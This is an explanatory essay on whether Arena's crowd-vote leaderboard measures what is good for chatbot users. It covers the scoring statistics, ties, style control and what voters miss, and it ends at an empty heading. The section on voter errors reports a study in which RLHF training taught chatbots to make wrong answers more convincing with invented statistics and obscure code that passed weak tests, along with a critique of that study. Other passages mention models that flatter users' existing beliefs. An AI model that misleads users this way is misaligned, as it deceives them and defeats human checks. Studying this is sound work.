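# Can crowdsourced pairwise voting measure whether chatbots serve human interests?

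## What is a crowd-vote leaderboard, and what would it mean for a chatbot to serve human interests?

A crowd-vote leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models based on ordinary people's choices between their answers. The largest is Arena, a website that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, under the name Chatbot Arena. A visitor types in a request, reads answers from two chatbots without knowing which models wrote them, and picks the better one. Arena collects millions of these pairwise votes, calculates a score for each model, and ranks the models by score. Most of them are large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, though Arena now also ranks systems that make images, video and software.

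A high score is good evidence that visitors liked a model's answers. People often also want to know whether using a chatbot does them any good and whether it harms anyone else. As with food, people can like answers that don't benefit them or dislike answers that do, and we cannot tell from the votes alone how often that happens.

### One vote

Suppose a woman has quarrelled with an old friend who made a joke at her expense over dinner, and neither has written since. She opens Arena in Battle mode, describes the dinner and asks whether she should end the friendship.

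The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, labeled Model A and Model B. Model A's answer is warm. It calls the joke a betrayal, tells her she is right to protect herself, and includes a draft farewell message. Model B's answer is less comfortable to read. It says that one dinner is weak evidence about a long friendship, that the friend may not know how the joke came across, and that a phone call would take little effort.

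She can keep talking to both models or vote right away. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of votes from the site's earlier years, lists four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after she votes. If she then types another message, two new models answer it, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*.

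Her vote now goes into the ranking. Arena computes it with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that gives each competitor one score and derives the chance of a win from the difference between two scores. Visitors can also compare two named models of their choice or chat with a single model, but the official ranking includes only votes cast while the names are hidden, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Since March 2026 Arena has also turned a tenth of its single-model chats into anonymous battles, and in May it began to count those votes too, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. These votes are always a choice of A or B, because Arena drops the cases where the user skips.

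Voters are unpaid and take part by choice. LMArena, as the company then called itself, argued in June 2025 that this makes the votes better, since they come from people with a real interest in their own questions. That seems right, because paid raters mostly judge questions that mean nothing to them. But voluntary voting also means that the votes come from a self-selected group. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that Arena's data reflect people's decisions to use the site and then to vote. Visitors may not bring a typical mix of questions either. In November 2026, the tasks Arena suggested to them on arrival were mostly things to build, such as a landing page, a dashboard or a browser game.

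Each battle record in Arena's released data contains the prompt, the two answers, the names of the models and the vote. It does not include the voter's reasons, whether she sent the farewell message, how the friend took it, or what she thought of the advice by the following spring.

### From student project to company

LMSYS, the research collective that built the site, wanted to test chatbots on open-ended requests, such as those for advice or a poem. These requests have no answer key, and it is very hard to write a program that grades the replies. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed to let users grade them. The group also wanted a method that could handle many models, place a new one after relatively few trials, and rank them all in a single order. The first leaderboard covered nine models and used 4,700 votes from 24 April to 1 May 2023, on mostly English prompts. LMSYS's own chatbot,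 Vicuna-13B, ranked first.

The project grew quickly. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues counted more than 240,000 votes in their 2024 paper, *Chatbot Arena*, and slides that Chiang and colleagues presented the same year put the figure above 1.5 million. In September 2024 the site moved to its own address, which LMSYS described in *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) as a way to give it more independence. In April 2025 the Berkeley researchers formed a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., which traded as LMArena. The site then had about a million visitors a month, according to McKay's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. The name became simply Arena in January 2026.

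According to the chief executive, Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*, the site had more than 10 million monthly visitors by the end of June 2026, and its users had held over 700 million conversations and cast over 82 million votes. These figures cover the whole platform, including images and video, and amount to about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. Votes are fewer than conversations partly because many conversations take place in the mode that has no voting.

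The $100 million in that title is annualised revenue from AI Evaluations, a service Arena launched in September 2025 that sells companies detailed analyses of how models do with Arena's users. Constantin (2026) notes in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that customers pay by use, so the income does not recur automatically. In October 2026 investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Constantin lists AI developers among the service's buyers, so Arena earns money from some of the companies whose products it ranks. When LMArena announced that it was becoming a company, it called staying neutral essential to the success of the business. It is essential, because developers have little reason to pay for a ranking that nobody trusts. But a leaderboard could treat every developer fairly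 and still reward qualities in their models that are not good for users.

### Why the scores matter

Developers advertise a high place on the leaderboard when they release a model. The Next Web (2026) reported in January that labs also consult the rankings before releases and product decisions.

Some of the anonymous models in battles are unreleased. Arena has tested such models under codenames since March 2024, and had run more than 300 of these tests by April 2025. Google's image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image first appeared there publicly as "Nano-Banana". Arena presents these tests as a way for ordinary users to influence a product while its makers can still change it. They also let a developer try several versions and publish the one voters liked best, which creates problems.

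The votes also matter for training. Developers routinely train chatbots on preference data, which records which of two answers people preferred, so that the model produces more of what people picked. Arena tells visitors in *How It Works* that it shares some of their feedback with developers for this purpose. In October 2026, Arena described training image generators on five million of its own votes, together with explicit scoring criteria. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on the live image leaderboard. Text models can learn from votes in the same way.

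Developers who train on votes, or use them to choose between versions, build the voters' preferences into products that reach a much larger public. If people's picks differ from what is good for them, the damage will reach that public too. The woman with the quarrel might never visit Arena, but she might ask an ordinary chatbot on her phone and get an answer that is warm partly because of what Arena's visitors picked last year.

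### What the votes are supposed to measure

Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, which is whether a measure tracks what people say it tracks. The term comes from testing, where researchers can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly and have to argue that a questionnaire measures it. A measure can be precise and still lack construct validity. For example, a bathroom scale can give the same reading ten times in a row and still be a poor measure of health. Similarly, another ten million votes would make Arena's scores more precise without changing what they measure.

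How well votes support a claim depends on what the claim is. Arena's founders began with a modest one. In their 2024 paper they set out to evaluate models by human preference, and in slides from that year they named "human satisfaction" as the ultimate metric. In June 2025 LMArena described the leaderboard as showing which models people "genuinely prefer". Votes are close to direct evidence for claims like these, at least for the people who vote.

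Other descriptions go further. *How It Works* asks visitors to decide which answer "best fits your needs", and needs are not the same as preferences. In his June 2026 post, Angelopoulos thanked voters for "guiding AI towards your values", compared voting on Arena to democracy and presented the company's evaluations as a way of ensuring that models benefit humanity. It would be unfair to read a thank-you note to users as a description of methods, but these are still claims about human interests, and preference votes do not establish them without further argument.

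Critics doubt that the argument can succeed. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that preference votes favour answers that seem helpful and put only weak pressure on models to be correct, honest and safe. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive a model is to typical users on typical questions. Its evidence there is that some companies tested many private versions and got more than their share of battles. That is a reason to distrust the order of the models, but it does not show that voters reward persuasion. Arena itself provided more telling evidence in July 2026, when it conceded that checking facts is slow and that votes may not always reflect whether an answer is true, and added an optional ranking that takes accuracy into account.

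### Four senses of "good for people"

"Good for people" can mean at least four things, and the quarrel shows how they differ.

The vote records which answer the woman picks now. Suppose she picks Model A's a minute after reading it, because she is hurt and its warmth helps. This is a snap judgment, made before she has checked anything, talked to anyone or seen any results. Her vote is still informative, because she knows how she feels and knows things about her friend that she never typed in.

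Her considered judgment may be different. Suppose she sleeps on it and rereads both answers. Someone who was at the dinner tells her the joke sounded affectionate, and someone else reminds her that this friend has mocked her for years. She might then switch to Model B's answer, or she might return to Model A's with better reasons. To measure considered judgments, researchers have to give people balanced information, opposing arguments and time before asking what they think.

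How she fares over time is a further question. A year later she may be lonely, or relieved to be rid of someone who belittled her. She can think carefully at the start and still get this wrong, because she has to predict how two people will behave. Looking back does not fully settle whether she chose well, since she lives through only one of the two possible years. To measure the effect of the advice, researchers would have to compare many people who received different advice. Some philosophers hold that a person's good just is what she would want for herself with full information, in which case her considered judgment comes close to defining it. Those who think that well-being consists in happiness, or in goods such as friendship itself, will treat her judgment and her well-being as distinct.

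The farewell message also affects the friend who receives it, though she wrote no prompt and has no vote. Effects on other people add up in a way that no single user can see. If a popular model leans slightly towards advising people to end relationships, each user gets one plausible piece of advice, but across millions of conversations many friendships end that might have recovered.

"Human interests" here covers how the user fares over time and how other people fare. Considered judgments are fallible evidence about those interests, but usually better evidence than snap judgments. The more pleasant answer can still be the better one. If the friend really has been cruel for years, Model A's draft may be the best advice for the woman.

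Only users' immediate picks are easy enough to collect 82 million times. There is also a principled case for relying on them, because the woman has a better claim to judge her own needs than a software company does. The practical question is under what conditions these picks can stand in for what users would judge after reflection, how they fare over time, and how other people are affected.

Sometimes the conditions are easy to meet. If she asks for a funnier birthday toast and laughs at one of the two drafts, she can see nearly everything that matters, and her pick settles which draft is better. The conditions are much harder to meet for her question about the friendship, because most of what matters happens later and some of it affects someone else.

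Leaderboard scores can track human interests even when many voters make mistakes, as long as those mistakes don't consistently favour the habits of particular models. Suppose Model B always gives better advice than Model A, but three voters in ten press the wrong button out of haste. Model B still wins 70 percent of its battles against Model A, and a few thousand votes put it safely ahead. But suppose six voters in ten choose whichever answer takes their side, which Model A's always does, and the other four choose the better advice. Model A then wins 60 percent of the battles, and collecting more votes makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

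## How do votes become a score, and what does the score leave out?

If Model A wins 60 percent of its battles against Model B, we know how voters compare those two, but not how either would do against other models. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models on its text leaderboard, which covers everyday chat. That makes about 91,000 possible pairs, many of which were never matched because Arena keeps adding new models and retiring old ones. To rank all the models, Arena assumes that each has a single strength that is the same in every battle, and estimates those strengths from 9.2 million votes.

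### From votes to scores

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that A beats B depends only on A's lead, which is A's score minus B's:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

Two chatbots with equal scores each have a one-half chance of winning. A 400-point lead gives the higher-scoring chatbot odds of 10 to 1, or about a 91 percent chance, as in chess. In its 2024 paper, LMSYS wrote the formula with e in place of 10 and without the 400. This changes only the units, and one unit in the paper equals about 174 points on the leaderboard.

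One model's lead over another is the base-10 logarithm of its odds of winning, multiplied by 400. A model that wins 64 battles out of 100 has odds of 64 to 36, which gives it a lead of 100 points. A lead of 15 points corresponds to a win rate of about 52 percent, which is hard to distinguish from 50 percent without thousands of votes.

Arena chooses the scores that make the actual votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. With two models, the scores reproduce the win rate exactly, but with three they usually can't match every result. Suppose A wins 64 of 100 battles against B, B wins 64 of 100 against C, and A wins 70 of 100 against C. The first two results put A 200 points above C, which implies 76 wins for A, but A won only 70, so no three scores can reproduce all three results. The best fit puts A about 83 points above B and B about 83 above C, which predicts 62 wins for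 A against B and 72 against C. These differ slightly from the actual 64 and 70, but both pairs add up to 134, so the fit matches A's total wins.

Arena shows some pairs of models far more often than others, partly because it favors matches between models of similar strength, where the outcome is most uncertain. LMSYS gave more weight to votes on rarely shown pairs, so that the scores are roughly what they would be if every pair had met equally often. When every pair counts equally, the models rank in the same order as under the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often voters, on average, prefer it to the others.

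The fit can also account for known biases. In battles that Arena creates from single-model chats, it found that voters favored the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that answered earlier in the conversation. Arena added a term to the fit for each bias, and it handles length and formatting similarly.

People still call the results Elo scores, after the chess rating system that Arena used until December 2023. Elo updates ratings after each game by moving points from the loser to the winner, and it moves more points if the result was a surprise. A constant called K scales the number of points moved. With K at 32, a common value in chess, a win over an equal opponent adds 16 points. Recent games count for more than old ones, which suits chess because players improve and decline.

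Most chatbots on the site stay the same after release, and Arena has the full record of their battles. LMSYS explained when it dropped Elo that the order of the battles should therefore not matter. Under Elo, it mattered enough that LMSYS had been shuffling the votes 1,000 times to get stable scores. Bradley-Terry uses the same formula for the chance of a win but fits all the votes at once. It gave almost the same ranking as the shuffled Elo scores, with better estimates of the uncertainty. According to *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024), fitting all the votes together lets the score settle, which a running score never does, but gives up the running score's ability to adapt when conditions change.

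### Ties

Voters often decline to pick a winner. In Arena's public log of 1.8 million battles from 2023 and 2024, 18.7 percent of votes were ties and another 17.0 percent were "both are bad", according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. The basic Bradley-Terry formula accepts only wins and losses, so LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss.

How ties are counted affects the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose A wins 45 battles, B wins 25, and 30 end in a tie. Counting ties as half-wins gives A 60 percent and a lead of 70 points. Dropping the ties gives A 64 percent and a lead of 102. Both results are valid, but the first uses all 100 battles and the second uses only the 70 that had a winner.

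Since the 1960s, statisticians have had models that give ties a separate probability, which rises as two scores get closer. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, tried two standard versions on Arena's data and found errors of more than 10 percent in the predicted ties. These versions used one setting for all pairs, but some chatbots tie more often than their scores predict. When the researchers let the tendency to tie vary between chatbots, the error fell about a hundredfold.

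### The current top ten

Arena publishes a confidence interval with each score, a range that allows for chance in which battles took place. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly roundup from a Chinese technology news site, listed these intervals for the week to 22 November. Its scores differ from those on Arena's own page by at most one point. The last column shows the formula's result for the leader's gap over each model.

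| Rank | Model | Score | Votes | Leader's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ± 10 | 4,262 | |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ± 5 | 27,193 | 51.0% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 ± 9 | 5,555 | 52.0% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1511 ± 6 | 16,158 | 52.3% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1506 ± 6 | 18,286 | 53.0% |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 | 1504 ± 4 | 45,315 | 53.3% |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1503 ± 9 | 5,216 | 53.4% |
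| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 ± 3 | 84,188 | 53.4% |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1503 ± 5 | 22,408 | 53.4% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 ± 4 | 64,074 | 53.7% |

Only 26 points separate Gemini 4 Carbon, in first place, from Claude Opus 4.7, in tenth. In 100 battles between them, Carbon should win about 54, counting ties as half-wins. Using the tenth model instead of the first therefore gives up very little, even by the voters' own standard. Larger gaps matter more. Carbon should win 78 of 100 battles against Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model that Arena lists at 1,305.

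Many of the ranks are uncertain too. Arena now reports a rank spread alongside each rank, from the best to the worst rank that the confidence intervals allow. In the figures above, Gemini 4 Argon could be anywhere from first to fourth, and Claude Fable 5.2, in seventh, could be as high as third.

Carbon leads on 4,262 votes, a twentieth of what Claude Opus 4.6 has. University of Michigan researchers who compared rating systems found Bradley-Terry accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons, and warned that a new model could look stronger than it is (*AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips*, 2025). LMArena has since added a weighting step to treat models with few battles fairly. Three recent newcomers give some reassurance. They had between 2,900 and 5,200 votes when IT之家 listed them in the top ten for early September. By late November their scores had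 moved by two to six points, some up and some down, all within the original intervals.

The scores' confidence intervals account only for chance, not for mistakes that many voters share. LMSYS calculated them with the sandwich estimator, a formula that works in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry model is only roughly true. In that case, the intervals measure the uncertainty in the model's best-fitting scores.

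### The product rule

If each model has a single score, the odds that A beats B multiplied by the odds that B beats C must equal the odds that A beats C. Researchers can check whether votes follow this product rule. In the three-model example, odds of 16 to 9 at each step give 256 to 81, which is the 76 percent given earlier. The invented votes broke the rule because A beat C only 70 percent of the time.

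Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the rule on 1.8 million real votes. They expected it to fail for closely related models, for a reason economists have known since 1960. Two recordings of the same symphony differ in only a few details, so if one has better sound, most listeners will pick it. But listeners choose between the symphony and a jazz record according to taste, and slightly better sound hardly affects that choice. The better recording therefore beats the other by more than their results against other records would suggest.

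Chatbots come in families of near-copies. The researchers used public information to label how closely the two models in each pair were related, without looking at the votes. For each kind of relationship, they then estimated a multiplier for how much more one-sided the votes were than the scores implied, with unrelated pairs as the baseline. The multiplier was 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes within one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. It applies to the logarithm of the odds, so a multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55 percent to 57 percent, and 70 percent to 76 percent.

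The two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 show the effect. The 70B model won 64.7 percent of its 7,797 decisive battles against the 8B model, but their results against the same other models implied that it would win 60.3 percent. Its lead was therefore about 105 points, instead of the 73 implied by the scores.

The effect is fairly solid, but its size is uncertain. It held up in checks for language, topic and the timing of releases. In a smaller set of votes from 2025, the multipliers were 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Together they rule out the plain model, but each is uncertain on its own. The main figures exclude ties, and they fall to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06 if each tie counts as half a win for both sides, as it does under Arena's rule. This is because related chatbots tie more often than other pairs, and each tie pulls their scores closer together.

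The results are good news for the ranking itself. The product rule held almost exactly for pairs of unrelated models, which supply about 89 percent of the votes. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected the scores to account for related models, the average model moved by 2.2 points and none moved by more than 8. No model swapped places with another version or size of itself. A correction based on how similar the answers were moved some models by up to 21 points in the 2025 votes, mostly those whose answers were unlike any other model's. A 21-point shift would matter in the current top ten, where 12 points separate third place from tenth, but it would still represent a small difference in how often voters prefer the model.

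The leaderboard makes a chatbot's new version and its old one look more alike than voters find them, and developers care a great deal about that comparison. A simple remedy is to have voters compare the two versions directly. The researchers estimate that about 260 such votes would measure the win rate to within three percentage points.

One number per model summarizes the votes well. This rules out one objection to the leaderboard, that preferences between chatbots are too inconsistent to rank.

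### A score with no zero

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 1,000 points to every model would leave every predicted win rate unchanged. Statisticians therefore have to choose a reference point by convention. LMSYS set one model's score to zero in its calculations, while Ameli and colleagues made the scores average zero. A score of 1,527 has meaning only relative to other scores on the same list.

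A model's rank also depends on its competitors. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second in early September with 1,505 points and eighth in late November with 1,503. Voters still liked it about as much relative to the older models, but several models they liked more had been added.

Arena's leaderboard ranks chatbots against each other, so the top model is the one voters like best among those available, and it may still be bad for the people who use it. If every chatbot began to give worse advice overnight but voters preferred the same ones just as often, the leaderboard would not change. Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her friend gets two answers that both tell her to end the friendship over one joke. If she picks the better-written one, that model's score rises. If she presses "both are bad" and Arena treats this like any other tie, the two scores move closer together rather than both falling.

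### Rising standards

The "both are bad" button records an absolute judgment that neither answer was good enough for the voter. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* uses these votes to test whether the public's standards change. The researchers kept only battles between two models that had stayed the same throughout. These were either dated versions that companies publish as fixed or open models with fixed weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior). This left 1.26 million anonymous votes on 2,231 pairs of models, from May 2023 to August 2024. The researchers then compared votes on the same pair in different months.

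Voters became steadily harsher toward the same models. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1 percent and, for a given pair of models, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of 2023 and 2024. The share rose for every one of them, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall.

Their choices between the two answers were much more stable. In 2024, when the site collected 92 percent of these votes, the stronger model won about two thirds of the decisive ones, with no clear trend. The share of "both are bad" votes grew by about 14 percentage points over the same months. The stronger model's share fell during 2023, but there are few votes from that period, and they cover a small set of early models.

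There is strong evidence that voters changed how they judged, rather than just asking harder questions. The log contains no prompts, only labels for features such as language, difficulty and whether the request involved code. Controlling for these labels barely changed the trend, which was still 1.30 points a month on easy English requests with a single exchange. The rise also appeared when the researchers followed the same voters over time, at 1.90 points a month, and newcomers who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. The log identifies voters only by network address, so "the same voter" may sometimes be a household or an office. The researchers also can't tell from it whether people demanded more or had become better at spotting flaws.

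The models on the site improved a great deal. The average model in the August 2024 battles scored 245 points above the average from May 2023, enough to win 78 percent of the time. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across all battles rose slightly, from 19.4 percent in the first month to 20.6 percent in the last.

These findings support Arena's decision to rank models by comparisons, since a ranking based on approval would have made unchanged models appear to get worse. They also show that the scores can miss large changes in users' satisfaction. The models gained 245 points, yet voters rejected both answers about as often as before. People may still have benefited from the improvement, since they may have brought more ambitious requests or come to take for granted help that would have delighted them a year earlier. Finding out would require measuring what the answers did for them.

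### What the score discards

Each vote counts as a win, a loss or, for a tie, half a win. LMSYS had a good reason to ask for so little, because it is difficult to get thousands of strangers to grade on the same scale. The method could handle degrees of preference, but the voting buttons don't record them, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

Suppose 100 people ask two models about their medicines. In 64 cases, the voters pick Model A because its wording is a little nicer. In the other 36, Model A fails to mention a dangerous interaction, and the voters notice and pick Model B. Model A finishes 100 points ahead. Most people would rather have Model B's help with their own medicines, but the score doesn't reflect this because the votes don't record how much each choice mattered.

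The score also leaves out voters' reasons. If one person picks an answer because it corrected their mistake, and another picks an answer because it didn't correct theirs, the two votes count the same.

The score also counts every vote equally, no matter who cast it. In the data on unchanged models, the most active 1 percent of voters, identified by network address, cast 22 percent of the votes. If these voters want different things from everyone else, they shift the ranking toward their own preferences.

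Later events never change a vote. If a man asks how to get his deposit back from his landlord, votes for the more confident answer, follows it and loses the money, his vote still counts as a win for the model that gave that answer.

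## What can a voter tell at the moment of voting?

People who defend crowd votes usually start with the weaknesses of benchmarks, the standard way to test language models. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. In its 2024 paper, LMSYS argued that such questions are too narrow to resemble what people ask chatbots. The questions can also leak into training data, so a model can score well because it has already seen the answers.

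Visitors to Arena bring their own questions, so the test never runs out of new ones. The models' names stay hidden, so a famous brand gets no advantage, and visitors decide for themselves what makes a good poem. When LMSYS sorted the prompts by topic, it found 600 clusters, the largest of which held only 1 percent of the prompts.

The best part of this case is that users know their own situations. A man who asks for a speech for his father's retirement party knows his father, the guests and which stories to leave out, so he can grade the speech better than any examiner could. But this argument applies only to qualities the voter can see, and many important ones are hard to see in the minute or so before a vote.

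### The 2024 comparison with experts

In the same paper, LMSYS compared its voters with experts. It used 160 battles that matched GPT-4 Turbo with either Llama-2-13B, a much weaker open model, or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The experts, graduate students at Berkeley, judged the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. They checked facts with tools such as search engines and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

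The crowd's votes matched an individual expert's choice 73 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the expert and the pair of models. The two experts matched each other 90 percent of the time on one pair and 79 percent on the other. LMSYS attributed the crowd's lower agreement mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Most of the disagreements between the experts were on prompts with no single right answer.

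These agreement rates are weak evidence that a single vote is right, because GPT-4 Turbo won most of the battles no matter who judged, so judges would often agree by chance. Against Llama-2-13B, the crowd preferred it 81 percent of the time and one expert preferred it 89 percent of the time. Two people picking at random at those rates would agree in about 75 percent of battles, ignoring ties. The crowd and that expert agreed in 73 percent. In the other three comparisons between the crowd and an expert, agreement was 5 to 12 points better than chance. The experts' agreement with each other was only 4 and 11 points better than chance.

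The agreement between the crowd and the experts is better evidence that the crowd puts models in the right order. Both groups clearly preferred GPT-4 Turbo, but the experts put it further ahead. On the leaderboard's scale, its lead over Llama-2-13B is about 250 points based on the crowd's votes and 330 to 370 based on the experts' choices. Its lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo is about 200 points for the crowd and 270 to 370 for the experts. One would expect this difference if the weaker models made more of the errors that quick readers miss.

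These gaps are all much larger than the 26 points between first and tenth place today. The models are also old. In November 2026, Arena ranked the versions of GPT-4 Turbo between 264th and 284th. The current leaders make fewer mistakes, and the ones they do make are probably harder for both experts and voters to spot. Agreement on an easy comparison in 2024 is therefore weak evidence about a close one now.

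### What a voter can see

Suppose a baker asks two models for a web page where customers can order cakes. She can tell within seconds, and better than an expert could, whether each page looks good, whether its wording suits her shop and whether it has the order form she asked for.

A voter has to click on the form to find out whether it works. Arena makes this easy for web development. Its instructions to the models, which Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* reproduces, require code that runs by itself, so voters can try the page instead of reading the code. If a button doesn't work, the model will lose her vote. But she will only find faults that her clicks trigger, and she probably won't test what happens when someone orders forty cakes for the same morning.

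One of the pages lists the allergens she must declare by law. She would have to leave Arena and look up the rules to check the list, but her vote counts the same whether or not she does.

The pages also list different delivery charges, and she will learn which one is profitable only after weeks of orders. Finally, one page might let strangers read her customers' addresses. This would harm people who never saw either answer, and she might never hear of it. LMSYS acknowledged in 2024 that its study measured models' helpfulness but not their safety.

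### Errors that voters miss

Voters could catch factual errors by looking things up, but the evidence suggests that they often miss them. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers and experts compare answers with deliberate flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. Readers can spot bad grammar or a missing paragraph at a glance, but they usually need to know or check the facts to spot a false sentence.

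*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people accept wrong answers even when their task is to find them. In one experiment, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge a chatbot's answer to a question about a passage, using the passage and the chatbot's argument for its answer. Passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In another experiment, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

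The readers accepted 41 to 47 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, and the students accepted 30 percent of the wrong programs. Arena's voters probably miss more, since nobody asks or pays them to look for errors.

These figures come from before the main part of the experiment, in which Wen and colleagues trained the chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard training method. A program called a reward model learns to predict which answers people will approve of, and developers train the chatbot to get high scores from it. One of the reward models in the study had learned from Arena votes.

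Training with that reward model barely improved the chatbot's accuracy, but readers approved of its answers 9 percentage points more often. They accepted 70 percent of its wrong answers, up from 47 percent before training. With a reward model built for the reading task, that share rose from 41 to 65 percent. In the programming task, the researchers rewarded the model when its programs passed two easy tests, and students accepted 48 percent of its wrong programs, up from 30 percent.

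The trained chatbot made its wrong answers more convincing. It backed them with invented statistics, and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves. Its programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on running a few tests, which the wrong programs often passed. One such program passed every test the students wrote but only 27 percent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58 percent, and its error was easy to find.

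Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the original study's training. The code cut each story off so early that, by GPT-4o's estimate, the chatbot could not have worked out the answer in 86 to 88 percent of cases. The reward model never saw the story. The chatbot therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

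The critics reran the experiment with an Arena-based reward model. They gave both programs the full stories, switched to a newer base model and made some smaller changes. Training now raised the chatbot's accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the tests on people or the other two training setups. They still think training on human approval could plausibly teach models to mislead.

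The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training on votes makes chatbots misleading, but it doesn't change the finding that readers with the passage in front of them accepted 70 percent of the wrong answers from a chatbot that had learned to sound right. In the rerun, a reward model trained on people's preferences made the chatbot more accurate once the reward model could compare the answers with the story, so those preferences seem to carry information about correctness.

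When voters miss errors, a more accurate model gets less credit on the leaderboard. Suppose two models write equally appealing answers, but one makes a serious factual mistake in 10 percent of them and the other in 5 percent. If voters caught every mistake and voted against it, the more accurate model would win 52.5 percent of battles, a lead of about 17 rating points. Its lead would shrink to about 9 points if they caught half of the mistakes, and to about 4 if they caught a quarter, which is less than the margin of error for most of the current top ten. Users would benefit a great deal from a model that makes half as many serious mistakes, but a slightly more attractive writing style in the other model could cancel out its advantage in votes.

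### Correcting for length and formatting

Voters can see an answer's length and layout before they read it. They also often pick a winner when there is almost nothing to judge. *Who Defines "Best"?* examined 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 and found more than 1,000 prompts that were only a greeting, such as "hi there". The two replies were often nearly the same, yet voters chose one over the other 79 percent of the time, compared with about 73 percent across all votes. The study suggests that these choices were arbitrary, in which case they mostly add noise. A shared preference for long or neatly formatted answers would be a more serious problem, because it would consistently help the same models.

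In August 2024, LMSYS introduced a correction called style control. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang asked why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high and why Claude ranked lower than its reputation suggested.

For each battle, the length difference is the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum. Differences in headers, bold phrases and lists are calculated the same way. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives a length difference of 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33. Dividing by the sum makes sense because readers hardly notice 20 extra tokens in a long answer but do notice them in a very short one.

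Next, they added these differences to the Bradley-Terry model as covariates, extra variables that may help explain who won. In the leaderboard's units, A's lead in a given battle becomes:

lead = A's score − B's score + w × length difference + similar terms for headers, bold and lists

The weight w measures how much voters reward length and is the same for every model. The last step is to refit the whole formula, which re-estimates all the scores and weights together.

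The fit can separate length from a model's strength because each model's answers vary in length. If models win more often when their answers are unusually long for them, w is positive, and models that usually write long answers lose points. Suppose A wins 64 percent of its battles against B, a lead of 100 points, and its answers are typically twice as long. If w is 150, length accounts for 50 of those points. A's corrected lead is then 50 points, so it should win about 57 percent of battles in which both answers have the same length and formatting.

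After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama-3.1-405B moved up substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first and Llama-3.1-405B rose to third. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended style control to emoji and emotional tone after newer models began to seem more expressive. Scale AI's rival leaderboard also controls for loading time, along with length and formatting, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

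Style control can remove real differences in quality along with differences in style. A worked explanation makes a math answer both longer and better, so some of the effect attributed to length is due to content. Li and colleagues acknowledged this and planned randomized trials to measure the effect of length directly. Arena gives a similar warning about tone, since positive answers may also tend to be better.

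The adjustment can also remove too little, because it covers only length and formatting. If two answers have the same length and layout but one supports its claim with a made-up quotation, all four differences are zero, and any votes that the quotation wins count toward the model's score. The same is true of a confident tone, a plausible but faulty argument, or agreement with whatever the user already believes. Statisticians could add a covariate for false claims, but they would first have to identify those claims by fact-checking, which is why Arena's optional accuracy ranking needs more than votes.

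### When a vote is good evidence

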